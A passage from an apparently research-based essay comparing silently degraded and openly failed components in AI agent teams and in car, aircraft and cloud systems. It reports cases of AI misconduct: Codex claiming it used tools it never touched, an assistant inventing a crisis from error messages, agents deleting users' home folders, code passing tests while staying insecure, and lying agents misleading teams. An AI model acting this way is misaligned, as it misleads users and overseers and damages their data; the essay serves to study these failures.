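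These figures are easy to misread. They estimate how much extra computing work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks went wrong. A single agent completed 46.6% of the tasks, so it failed on 53.4%. The independent agents failed on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times as many. The other three structures failed between 0.98 and 1.03 times as often as the single agent. (The paper itself gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3, which doesn't match its table of success rates.)

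The independent agents also did not vote. A program joined their outputs, so nothing could cancel out a mistake. Kim, Gu and colleagues injected no faults, and all the agents were working normally. Their results show that teams without any checking do worse, but provide little evidence about what happens when one member degrades.

### A lost message compared with a wrong one

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published comparison of missing and faulty messages between agents. The study included more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks, such as repairing software, managing an online shop and finding information on a discussion forum. In matched runs, the researchers dropped the same message, delivered it too late, removed parts of it, altered its content or replaced it with an outdated one.

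The experiments used three recent open-weight models and three team designs. In the first design, a chain, a planner gives a worker a task, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. In the second, the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. In the third, a supervisor assigns the task and checks the result.

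With only one route, the chain and the supervisor's team each completed about 3% of the tasks across all the faults. Adding a second route to the chain raised its success rate by about 67 percentage points when the worker's evidence was lost on the way to the verifier, but by only about 42 points when the evidence was altered. This difference supports the claim that degraded components can be more dangerous than failed ones. The likely reason is that a deciding agent with one copy of the evidence can use it, while an agent with two conflicting copies has to work out which is right.

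The results varied greatly between tasks. For the team with two routes, the success rates were as follows:

| Task | Evidence lost | Parts missing | Content altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum | 93–100% | 2% | 33% |
| Software repair | 79–100% | 0% | 97% |
| Office work | 43–100% | 0% | 67% |
| Online shopping | 0–53% | 47% | 0.4% |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable because the first gives the range across the three models and includes only tasks that the team had completed when no fault occurred, while the others give one overall figure. Even so, incomplete evidence did far more harm than lost evidence in the forum and software repair tasks. Altered evidence also did more harm than lost evidence in the forum tasks, but it hardly mattered in software repair. Shopping tasks often failed whichever fault occurred.

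Part of the measured damage from incomplete evidence comes from how runs are scored. In one forum task, the team gave the right answer, but the run counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted evidence with three required items missing. That scoring is reasonable if somebody needs to rely on the evidence, but this kind of failure is different from a wrong answer.

The faults also differed in how visible they were. Where the records were complete, 76% of the failures caused by missing parts and 26% of those caused by altered content gave no immediate sign of trouble. Every failure caused by lost or late evidence gave an immediate sign. The success rates don't reflect this difference, because a task that visibly stops counts the same as one that ends with a confident wrong answer. People will probably ask for a report that never arrives, but they may act on a wrong one. The study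 therefore probably understates the advantage of silence, at least for tasks that can wait.

A lost message can also prompt an agent to try again. In the shop's administration tasks, the worker repeatedly looked up tables. In 110 runs with one of the models, one of these results was lost. The worker obtained another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. In 110 matched runs, the evidence was lost at the final stage instead, after the worker had finished looking things up, and none of these runs recovered.

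The team's structure mattered more than the model. Switching to the design with two routes rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%.

However, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues damaged messages, not agents. The worker was healthy, and the second route carried its evidence as it was before the fault. That route would have been little help if the worker itself had been wrong, because both copies would have contained the same mistake, or if it had crashed, because neither copy would have existed. A direct test would need two workers, one that sometimes makes mistakes and sometimes stops, and one that stays healthy throughout. The comparison between degraded and failed components remains largely untested for AI agents.

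Researchers can create a degraded agent for such a test by flipping bits in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flipped two random bits to imitate *hardware faults*, which can affect finished models as well as training. Some agents recovered during the task, though the faulty runs could produce 38% more text on average. Others used a wrong number or setting in one of their actions but otherwise worked coherently, so a teammate would have no obvious reason to distrust them.

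### Bad data without an error message

An agent also depends on its tools, such as search engines and databases. A tool can fail openly, or it can return bad data without signalling an error. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compared the two by recording an agent's run, then replaying it with one tool's response changed. The tests used single agents, so the results show how well an agent recognises a degraded component but not how failing to recognise one would affect a team.

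Forty of the scenarios involved open failures: a tool took too long, returned an error, refused permission or changed the format of its data. In another forty, the data was out of date, contradicted another source, answered a different question or was empty. To pass, an agent had to recognise the problem and neither trust the bad result nor invent another.

| Agent | Open failures handled, out of 40 | Bad data handled, out of 40 |
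|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (two set-ups) | 40 in each | 19 in each |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 |

The agents handled 92% of the open failures but less than half of the bad data. Every agent did worst on bad data, even compared with a further forty scenarios involving attacks such as hidden instructions. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five set-ups presented this figure as current, while the other two gave an up-to-date figure of about 1.43 billion.

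Open failures were also easier to fix. Automatically repeating the request raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. None of the fixes raised its score on out-of-date data above 4, since repeating the request returns the same outdated figure.

But silence wasn't always safe. The hardest fault was an empty result with no error message, which the agents handled only 42% of the time. An agent that searches for a customer's unpaid bills and gets nothing back may conclude that there aren't any. As with the smoke detector, silence already has a meaning. After a timeout, the agent can know that it has no answer, but even that didn't always help. When a tool for checking a schedule timed out, Llama still told the user that the schedule was valid.

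Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves, ten for each fault, and regard their findings as a hypothesis. A pass also doesn't mean the task succeeded, since an agent that correctly reports a timeout misleads no one but still leaves the user without an answer.

### Six malicious members out of seven

Some teams of AI agents appear to have coped with far more bad members than the one-third limit allows. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues in November 2025, teams of seven answered school mathematics questions with up to six "malicious" members. Teams with six still answered 70% to 90% of the questions correctly, depending on how the members were connected.

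The "malicious" members were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo with the ordinary instruction to solve the problem step by step, and they were not trying to deceive anyone. The one honest member was GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. The test used only ten questions, chosen because stronger models tended to get them right and weaker ones didn't.

Even so, the seven members were right between 63% and 71% of the time on average before they saw one another's answers. If the honest member was always right, the other six must have been right between 57% and 67% of the time. If each of those six were independently right 60% of the time, a simple majority vote of all seven would be right 82% of the time, about what the experiment found. The result can therefore be explained without any special resistance to malicious agents.

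A second experiment by Zheng and colleagues, which is harder to dismiss, used two versions of the Llama model. The average accuracy at the start was exactly one in seven, as it would be if six of the seven members were wrong on every question. The group still chose the right answer to all ten questions in every network. A small classifier estimated from each model's internal activity how likely that model's answer was to be right, and the group followed these estimates instead of the majority.

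Neither experiment contradicts the theorem, which assumes that members can't judge a message by its content. Agents can check the answer to a mathematics problem. If six agents say that the solution of 17*x* = 391 is 21 and one says 23, any of them can multiply 17 by 23 and get 391, so the correct answer can win without the others having to trust its only supporter. In the second experiment, the classifier's estimates provided similar evidence, at least as long as nobody tampered with them. The theorem is also about guarantees, and ten correct answers don't guarantee that the next one will be correct.

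### When members lie about their confidence

Zheng and colleagues' method gives more weight to confident members. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues tested it with members that gave bad answers and always reported complete confidence. Three of these members worked with four honest copies of GPT-5.6 on problems from a university-run mathematics competition. The honest agents were right every time before reading any messages, but only 10% of the time afterwards.

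The alternative was the filtering rule described earlier, in which agents rate one another's answers and discard the worst. With this rule, the honest agents stayed right 93% of the time, even though three of the seven agents were bad, which exceeds the one-third limit.

One liar could ruin the accuracy of a team that trusted reported confidence. On another set of competition problems, four copies of a smaller model worked with two weaker honest agents and one liar. At first, the four were right 74% to 78% of the time. After the exchange, their accuracy fell to zero in two of the three networks tested and to 18% in the third. In principle, seven members are enough to outvote two liars, but this procedure gave the most weight to whoever claimed the most confidence.

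Lee and colleagues did not test silent liars, but the honest agents' accuracy before the exchange, when they had received no messages from anyone, is a rough substitute. With three confident liars on the first set of problems, the honest agents' accuracy was 90 percentage points lower after the exchange than before it when they trusted the liars, and 7 points lower when they checked. The comparison is imperfect because the honest agents could still have helped one another if the liars had been silent. But the results fit the hypothesis that a degraded component is most harmful when others depend on it and can't tell that it is wrong.

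Weaker agents gained less from checking other agents' answers than from trusting them. In a team with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 17 to 33 points when it relied on the others' reported confidence, but by only 4 to 13 points when it judged their answers itself. In the same exchanges, the stronger agents lost 31 to 39 points by trusting reported confidence and at most 4 by checking. An agent that can't recognise a good answer gains more from trusting others, as long as most of them are reliable.

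### When answers are hard to check

Teams were much less reliable on questions whose answers could not be checked with a simple calculation. Zheng and colleagues also gave their seven-agent teams ten requests that can sound dangerous but may be harmless, such as questions about historical events, and scored how appropriately the agents responded. Teams with six weaker members were right on 10% to 90% of these requests, depending on the communication network. When all messages went through a central agent, the team was right on 90% if that agent was the stronger model and 10% if it was one of the weaker ones. On the mathematics questions, those figures were 90% and 80%.

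Asking the agents how confident they were didn't solve the problem. With a weaker model at the centre, the members' average accuracy on these requests fell from 17% to 4% after they exchanged answers and confidence ratings.

Checking can still help outside mathematics. With Lee and colleagues' filtering rule, the accuracy of GPT-5 agents on 30 common-sense questions fell from 83% or 84% to between 78% and 82%, while trusting reported confidence cut it to 39% or less. But these questions had definite right answers, and GPT-5 could already answer most of them correctly. An overconfident agent could give correct answers low ratings and discard them. The evidence on correlated errors also suggests that many models share blind spots, so one model could check another's wrong answer and approve it.

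Mistakes that are hard to spot sometimes do little measurable damage. Huang and colleagues found that agents often overlooked errors in translation and in judgements of text, yet a faulty member lowered teams' performance by only about 5 points on those tasks, compared with 23 on programming. One wrong line can make a whole program fail, while a clumsy sentence barely changes a translation's score. A degraded agent should be most dangerous on tasks where a small mistake can ruin the result and nobody can easily check for it, such as choosing a drug dose from incomplete records. Agents on such a team, much like the Byzantine lieutenants, can rely only on what the others tell them.

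## Records of AI agents in use

In an experiment, researchers choose which fault the agents will face. Records of agents at work show which faults arise on their own and how many come with an error message. Some records come from test runs, in which researchers set the tasks and can check the results. Others come from live systems, where a mistake enters the record only if somebody notices it.

Many researchers use the term "silent failure" for a silent error, meaning a wrong result with no error signal.

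### Test runs that end in a wrong answer

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, recorded runs of 12 ready-made teams of AI agents. To study failures, they gave three of the teams questions with known answers, using six models from Google and OpenAI that newer ones have since overtaken. One of the six, GPT-4o mini, also sorted the failures by type:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Counted as |
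|---|---|---|
| Required content missing, or answer too vague | 47.6% | Silent |
| Wrong fact | 27.7% | Silent |
| Empty answer | 16.0% | Explicit |
| Program error | 6.4% | Explicit |
| Out of time | 1.9% | Explicit |

By this count, about 75% of the failures, not of all runs, were silent. One of the teams was right about 71% of the time, so if about 75% of its failures were also silent, about 22% of its runs ended in a silent error.

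The 75% figure depends heavily on which failures count as silent. A person who asks for three figures and gets two can see that something is missing, so some of the incomplete answers were probably not silent. If none of the incomplete answers counted as silent, the share would fall to 28%. An empty answer is obvious to a person but not always to another agent, as the *AgentCheck* tests showed. Counting empty answers as silent would raise the share from 75% to 91%.

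Ma and colleagues had three other models act as judges and sort the failures again. They gave each judge the team's final answer, the correct answer and the same list of categories. The judges often agreed on whether an answer was right, but differed substantially on how to classify the wrong ones. In one case, a team replied that it couldn't answer because its tools had no way to find the information. One judge labeled this open refusal an empty answer and another labeled it a wrong fact. Neither label fits well, and the same reply could count as an explicit failure or a silent one, depending on the judge.

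Judges that see only the text can also fail to notice that a team never finished. In some runs, one agent found the right answer and another kept rejecting it until time ran out. The user got no answer, but a judge that saw the right answer in the text could mark the run as a success.

### Code that passes its tests but is not secure

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower kind of silent error. They gave each of seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o mini, 150 programming tasks that called for secure code, such as repairing a known weakness. They discarded 20 attempts that crashed, timed out or produced incomplete output, leaving 1,030.

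An attempt counted as a silent error if it met three conditions:

1. The code was valid and passed the available functional tests.
2. An automatic security scan, or a formula that scores risky patterns in code, flagged it.
3. A person confirmed that it contained a relevant weakness.

The automatic checks flagged 252 attempts, and manual review confirmed 170, including 39 in which the agent had partly fixed the problem. In one confirmed case, the original program built a command from a user's input and ran it, which would let an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous step in place. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

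The 170 cases are 16.5% of the attempts, but this isn't a general error rate, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to explore patterns they had already seen. The count also leaves out any weakness that neither automatic check flagged. When two researchers independently assessed 35 flagged cases, they agreed on 30 about whether there was a real weakness.

Most of the faulty programs written by teams had passed an AI reviewer, which rarely mentioned the weakness. This doesn't show that AI reviewers are nearly useless, because the 170 attempts in the sample exclude any in which a reviewer caught a weakness and the team fixed it. To measure how often reviewers catch weaknesses, researchers would also have to count the ones that teams fixed.

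The cases give some indication of what a crash would have done. In 52 of them, the agent added a weakness that the original code didn't have. An agent that stopped before writing any code could not have done this. In the other 118, the agent left out a necessary defence or wrote a weak one. A crash would often have left the code about as insecure, but the task would have been visibly unfinished.

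Bai and colleagues suggest that a defence that attackers can bypass may be riskier than no defence, because people assume the problem is solved. On their risk score, weak defences averaged 17.7 and missing ones 5.8. However, code in which the agent had left a dangerous command in place averaged 16.7, almost as high. The suggestion is plausible, but the score measures patterns in the code, not how people respond to it. Testing the suggestion would require observing the people who approve the code.

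### An invented crisis and a muted assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the most detailed record from live operation, though it covers a single system, a personal assistant that answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something went wrong while the automated checks reported no problem.

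In one incident, the assistant reported a crisis that had never happened:

1. A nightly job used a language model to pick out notable points from about 290 notes. A malformed character cut one request short, and the system rejected it with an error.
2. The program sent its error messages through the same channel as its results, so the next step saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a notable point.
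3. The job then asked a model to find connections between the points. The model turned the error messages into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models.
4. The assistant sent this analysis to its user as a routine digest.

Wu says incidents of this kind went unnoticed for hours to days. The most important repair was to send error messages through a separate channel. If the job had stopped at the first error, the user would have received no digest, which would have been less misleading than a false one.

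In another incident, the assistant accidentally muted itself:

1. After handling an alert, the agent saved a note that the task was complete in a file called HEARTBEAT.md.
2. The surrounding software reserved that filename for its own use. If the file contained any text, the software told the model to reply with a fixed code whenever nothing needed attention.
3. The model began answering every message with the code.
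4. Another part of the software removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user received nothing.

This lasted 13 hours. The automated checks kept passing during both incidents, so the user was probably the one who noticed. People reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of all the problems in the record.

The user could not tell the muted assistant from a crashed one. A crash might have set off an alarm sooner, but crashes are easier to detect than wrong answers only if the alarms for them work. The same record includes a complete failure of the message gateway that lasted nine hours because three alarms failed. One did not sound because it was night, another wrote a warning to a log without alerting anybody, and the third, a restart program, reported success without checking.

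### A false account instead of a missing signal

Wu compares the invented crisis with a gray failure, in which a server degrades without triggering a warning in its monitoring. A degraded agent can give its user a fluent explanation of events that never happened. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" and considers it worse than a gray failure, because the user has reason to believe that all is well and may act on the false account.

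Unlike a server that merely runs slowly, a degraded AI agent can tell users to do things unrelated to their request. In one case, an automatic alert entered the chat history, and 36 minutes later the user asked an unrelated question about the system's design. The assistant replied as if it had been asked to deal with the alert, and told the user to give a background program full access to the computer's disk.

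The difference is real, but smaller than Wu suggests. Machines that don't use language can also send false information that looks valid, as the air data unit on Qantas flight 72 did. One of Wu's four examples of fabrication didn't come from a language model either. When a model call failed, a simple program filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it. The review looked plausible enough that the problem went unnoticed for weeks. Language models add the ability to turn almost any input, including an error message, into something that reads like a normal report.

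A single system can show that such failures happen and how they unfold, but not how common they are elsewhere. Wu also excluded crashes that set off a working alarm, so the record can't show whether crashes or silent errors did more harm. The 70% figure partly reflects an unusually attentive user and the exclusion of everything that tests caught in time. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, ran the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper, and no independent reviewers checked the classifications.

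Wu's times to discovery have a similar limitation. They range from 13 hours to 60 days but exclude problems that nobody had found by the end of the study, some of which may have lasted longer. In the 60-day case, a backup kept failing because the operating system denied it access to a disk. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal.

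The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the further checks already in place would not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked a repeat of 13 of them. For months, 67 of the checks had also contained no working code, so they always passed without checking anything.

### Why one product crashes and another carries on

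Bug reports cover many more users than Wu's study, though in less detail. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 reports about four products. Codex and Gemini-CLI are programming agents from OpenAI and Google, and LangChain and CrewAI are toolkits for building agents. The researchers selected bugs that appeared only when a model gave a particular response and the surrounding software handled it badly.

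| Product | Reports | Silent errors | Crashes | Other visible problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82 | 68% | 2% | 29% |
| CrewAI | 36 | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Gemini-CLI | 90 | 37% | 26% | 38% |
| LangChain | 47 | 11% | 79% | 11% |

The other problems were error messages in place of answers, endless retries and agents that hung.

Much of the variation comes from the surrounding software. For example, a model may try to open a file but give the filename in the wrong format. LangChain usually passed on the resulting error, and the agent crashed in 11 of 12 such reports. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model so it could try again, and in 13 of 29 reports it got stuck repeating the attempt. CrewAI displayed the raw error as output in five of seven reports.

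Software can't detect every mistake. Of the 67 reports in which a model ignored an instruction but still wrote a well-formed reply, 54 involved a silent error. Of the 20 in which a model invented a fact about its work or the user's computer, 18 did. In one of these, Codex said it had started a program, opened a browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. It had no access to those tools, and the log showed no attempt to use them.

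A stopped agent can also look like a working one. Another Codex user received a message that the agent was continuing and would return when it finished, but its turn had already ended. The user suggested that the software announce when a run stops unexpectedly. A developer replied that the team could do little except train the model better.

These percentages don't show which product is safest, because if a product rarely crashes, silent errors will make up a large share of its reported bugs even if they are rare in use. The selection rules also differed. A Codex or Gemini-CLI report needed either a linked code change or comments from at least three people besides its author, while a LangChain report needed both. These rules may have favoured bugs that were easy to reproduce, such as crashes. Silent errors are probably underreported everywhere, because users can't report what they haven't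 noticed. By contrast, the report with the most user engagement, at 81 comments, was about a LangChain crash.

### Seven weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In spring 2026, a widely used programming agent got worse while remaining in service. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Result |
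|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, and the agent became forgetful |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off, and Anthropic told users about it. At the higher setting, the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The second change was a clearer case of degradation, because the agent kept working while losing the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps.

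Anthropic's checks missed the problems partly because each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

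The instruction to write shorter messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation. The company says users made the repairs possible by sending in specific, reproducible examples. According to the trade news site LeadDev, one user supported her complaint with an analysis of 6,852 session files, and the company gave its explanation only after weeks of complaints.

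In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse, but InfoQ (2025) reports that the decline first looked like normal variation. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that corrects itself can hide the fault that causes its errors, as a disk can when it retries failed reads. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes how engineers investigated complaints about Codex that autumn, although neither their own use nor the main product statistics had shown an immediate problem.

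It is harder to say whether the deletion bug did more harm than a crash would have, because Anthropic's report doesn't estimate how much work was lost and nobody outside the company can supply the figure. If affected users lost 5% of their useful work for 15 days, the loss equaled that of an 18-hour outage. A crash in every resumed session would probably have prompted a repair much sooner than that, and so done less harm than the bug. If users lost only 0.5%, the equivalent outage is less than two hours, and a crash could easily have been worse.

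### When the agent can delete files

Silent errors are common in all these records, and people often find them late. But none of the studies compares an agent that gives wrong results with the same agent when it is stopped, so the difference in harm is nearly always inferred.

That inference is easiest when an agent takes a destructive action. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation of a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to change the computer's setting for the user's home folder to point to a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the home folder. If the agent had crashed before the deletion, the files would have survived.

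The harm depended on what the agent could do. The deletions happened mostly when users had given it full access to the computer and were running it without the protections that normally confine it or review its actions. Because the files were gone at once, the harm didn't depend on a long delay before anyone noticed.

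## Designs that make a faulty component stop

An agent that stops before it deletes the wrong folder does no damage, but something has to make it stop. Designers of control computers for cars and aircraft face the same problem, and much of their work aims to make a component stop producing output when it would otherwise misbehave.

A component can't reliably check itself, because the fault may lie in the part that does the checking. Schlichting and Schneider's fail-stop processor, which halts before any error becomes visible, is therefore an ideal. Designers approximate it by having several ordinary processors check one another.

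### Two units that compare results

The simplest approximation is a self-checking pair:

1. Two identical units receive the same input and do the same calculation.
2. A comparator checks whether their outputs match.
3. If the outputs match, the comparator passes one of them on.
4. If they differ, it disconnects both units.

When the outputs of two paired units differ, both units have to stop because the difference doesn't show which one is wrong. A pair costs less than a voting system, which needs a third unit, but it stops more often than a single unit would. If each unit breaks down on one day in a thousand, the pair stops on about two days in a thousand.

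Schneider extended the idea to cover *k* faults at once, using *k* + 1 processors to run the program and 2*k* + 1 to store its results. The storage processors accept a result only if all copies of the program send the same one. Otherwise they record that the unit has failed, signal its processors to halt, and keep the last good data for the unit that takes over. One healthy copy of the program is enough to expose a wrong result, but most of the storage processors must be healthy for the data to survive.

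To handle one fault, a unit needs two processors to run the program and three for storage. A system that needed four of these units and a spare would use 25 ordinary processors, or 13 if all five units shared the same three storage processors.

A cheaper method is to have one processor do the calculation twice and compare the results. *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) reports tests of this method on MARS, an experimental control computer made of units designed to be fail-silent. The researchers exposed a unit's main processor to radiation that flips bits inside the chip, then counted how many of the resulting errors made the unit send a wrong message that looked valid.

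With only the built-in hardware and software checks, 2.4% of the errors let a wrong message through. Adding checksums to the messages and running each task twice reduced this to 0.5%. The remaining cases surprised the researchers, because a brief fault should not spoil both runs in the same way. They suspected that the radiation had sometimes caused a longer-lasting electrical fault that affected both runs alike. When they added a third run on data with a known answer, no more wrong messages got through, which is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

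### A guardian for a shared line

In many car and aircraft networks, the units share a line and take turns transmitting on a fixed timetable. If a unit stops working, its slot stays empty and the others carry on. But a unit that transmits at the wrong times, which engineers call a "babbling idiot", can garble all the other units' messages.

A guardian is a separate circuit between a unit and the line. It has its own clock and a copy of the timetable, and it connects the unit to the line only during the unit's slot. The other units therefore receive nothing from a babbling unit outside its slot.

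Lari, Dehbashi and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Babbling Idiot Failures in FlexRay-Based Networkes*, measured the benefit in a simulated network of four units. FlexRay is a car network that divides its timetable into a fixed part, with equal slots, and a flexible part, in which units send messages of varying length as needed. The researchers flipped 35,680 bits, one at a time, in the circuit that connects one unit to the network.

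| Protection | Faults that caused babbling | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 1,632 | 4.57% |
| Standard guardian | 268 | 0.75% |
| Improved guardian | 0 | 0% |

The standard guardian left the line open throughout the flexible part of the timetable, where all 268 remaining cases occurred. The improved version opens the line only when the unit's turn comes and closes it when the message ends. It had no cases in 35,680 tests, which is strong evidence but still compatible with a true rate of about one in 12,000. Lari and colleagues also tested faults only in the unit, not in the guardian.

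MARS had a similar circuit, which detected between 1.9% and 11.6% of the errors, depending on how the researchers caused the faults. No unit in their tests disturbed the network by transmitting out of turn.

The position of the guardian matters too. *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2003) describes tests that caused the same faults in two versions of a network. When the units shared one line, errors spread from the faulty unit to healthy ones. When each unit had its own line to a central device that could isolate it, the researchers saw no errors spread.

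Guardians are expensive. *A Network-Agnostic Approach to Enforcing Collision-Free Time-Triggered Communication* (2023) points out that each new type of network needs its own guardian, which adds complexity and must go through safety certification.

A guardian that checks only timing also lets through a wrong value that arrives on schedule, like the false air data on Qantas flight 72. A checksum may not help either if the data is corrupted before the checksum is added. In *Dependability assessment of by-wire control systems using fault injection*, Blanc, Bonastre and Gil disturbed the wires that carried data to a unit's network chip, which then added the checksum. Wrong data went out undetected in 55% of the tests when they held a wire at 0 and in 12% when they held it at 1.

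### Watchdogs

A watchdog timer deals with a program that hangs. The timer counts down, and if the program doesn't reset it before it reaches zero, the timer restarts the whole unit. In MARS, a unit that detected an error in itself saved a description of the problem, stopped, and waited for its watchdog to restart it.

A watchdog can't detect a program that calculates wrongly but still resets the timer on time. A watchdog can also fail unnoticed. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, a malformed character crashed a monitoring program, which stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. The repaired version regularly updates a file, and a separate job checks the file's age.

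### Fencing off a replaced server

Some components come back after others have replaced them. Suppose a database's leader freezes for a minute and the followers elect a new one. The old leader then resumes and finishes a change it had already started, overwriting newer data. Fencing prevents this by cutting off the old leader, often in this way:

1. Each new leader receives a higher number than the last one.
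2. The leader attaches its number to every change it sends.
3. The storage rejects any change whose number is lower than the highest it has seen.

A cruder form of fencing switches off the old leader's power before the new leader starts work.

The storage has to compare the numbers at the moment of the change. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage that began because a program had checked too early. DynamoDB is a database on which many of Amazon's other cloud services depend. Three programs called Enactors independently update its entries in the internet's address directory by applying plans that another program produces. On the night of 19 October 2025, two of them interfered with each other:

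1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the current one and started to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The slow Enactor did not check again, and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor then deleted all the plans that were much older than its own, including the one now in use. The database's main directory entry was left empty.

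Programs could not open new connections to the database in that region for almost three hours, and related problems lasted until the next afternoon. The deletion also stopped the Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the directory by hand.

If the slow Enactor had crashed, the other two would probably have kept the directory up to date, which is why AWS runs three. A fence that rejected the old plan in step 3 would also have prevented the outage. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and promised to fix the timing flaw and add protection against incorrect plans before turning it back on.

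### Whether to remove a suspect

These methods usually act on clear evidence, such as two outputs that differ or a message sent out of turn. Operators often have only a suspicion, and acting on it can do more harm than good.

Suppose 1% of an operator's 10,000 servers are degraded. A test flags 90% of the degraded servers and 5% of the healthy ones, which is 90 degraded servers and 495 healthy ones. A flagged server therefore has a 90 / 585, or about 15%, chance of being degraded.

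If the operator removes every flagged server, 5.5 healthy ones go for each degraded one. Removal therefore pays only if leaving a degraded server in place costs more than 5.5 times as much as removing a healthy one. In general, this break-even ratio is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd*)

where *p* is the share of components that are degraded, *d* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of healthy components that it flags by mistake. The rarer the fault, the higher the ratio. If only 0.1% of the servers were degraded, it would be about 55. The ARPANET's operators made a similar judgement when they switched off a hardware check whose alarms mostly seemed to be false.

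A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the operator removes only servers that fail two equally accurate tests, about 77% of those removed are degraded and the break-even ratio falls to 0.3. But 19% of the degraded servers stay in service, up from 10%. Repeating the same test may help much less, because whatever caused the first false alarm may still be there.

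How long a fault goes unfound can matter more than the harm it does per hour. In Lu and colleagues' HBase experiment, one slow machine reduced the cluster's throughput by 97%, and shutting it down reduced throughput by 54%. Suppose the test above flags a machine in that cluster, and a replacement takes an hour to install. Removing the machine loses 54% of an hour's work, whether or not it was healthy. Leaving it running has a 15% chance of losing 97%, an average of about 15% of each hour's work until somebody finds the fault. Removal is therefore worthwhile if finding the fault would otherwise take more than about 3.6 hours, and finding slow hardware often takes weeks.

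### When stopping does the harm

A railway signal can turn red when its computers disagree, because a stopped train is usually safe. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so its control system can shut down a faulty computer only if another one takes over. Two self-checking pairs of computers can provide this backup. If each computer has a one in a thousand chance of failing during a flight, each pair stops on about two flights in a thousand, and both stop on about four in a million.

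That calculation leaves out faults that affect both pairs. If a shared software error stopped both pairs on ten flights in a million, it would cause more than twice as many total losses as all the independent faults. All three flight control computers of the A330 at Taipei shut down at once, although each was a backup for the others.

Rules for removing faulty members can shut down a whole group. Blanc and colleagues found this in an early version of a network chip designed for cars and aircraft. Before transmitting, each unit checked that it had received more valid messages than invalid or missing ones, and shut itself down if it had not. The researchers sent a short false pulse just before a real message. Units that had started listening slightly early counted both the pulse and the message as invalid. In a network of four, one false pulse could therefore count twice against a healthy sender,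 and all four units shut down one after another.

The test program simulated electronic brakes, which should never fall silent in a moving car. A later version of the chip counted at most one invalid message per slot, which prevents this collapse. In 3,000 tests with a single fault, the network stayed consistent.

In other tests of the same technology, Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues (2003) also found that one faulty unit could endanger the rest, in networks of four and five units that shared one line (*Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol*). *Protocol Membership Agreement in Distributed Communication System* (2003) attributes this partly to membership rules that were too strict. As on the space shuttle, a unit slightly out of specification looked healthy to some members and faulty to others, and healthy units could be harmed by the disagreement.

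Amazon's October 2025 outage shows the same problem on a much larger scale. Hours after engineers had restored the database's directory entry, health checks began removing working equipment from the company's network load balancers:

1. The earlier failure had delayed the network settings of newly started servers.
2. The health-checking system put some of these servers into service before their settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the equipment was healthy.
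3. Later checks passed, so the system repeatedly removed equipment and put it back.
4. All this switching overloaded the health-checking system. Its checks ran late, which triggered an automatic move away from entire zones, each made up of one or more data centres.
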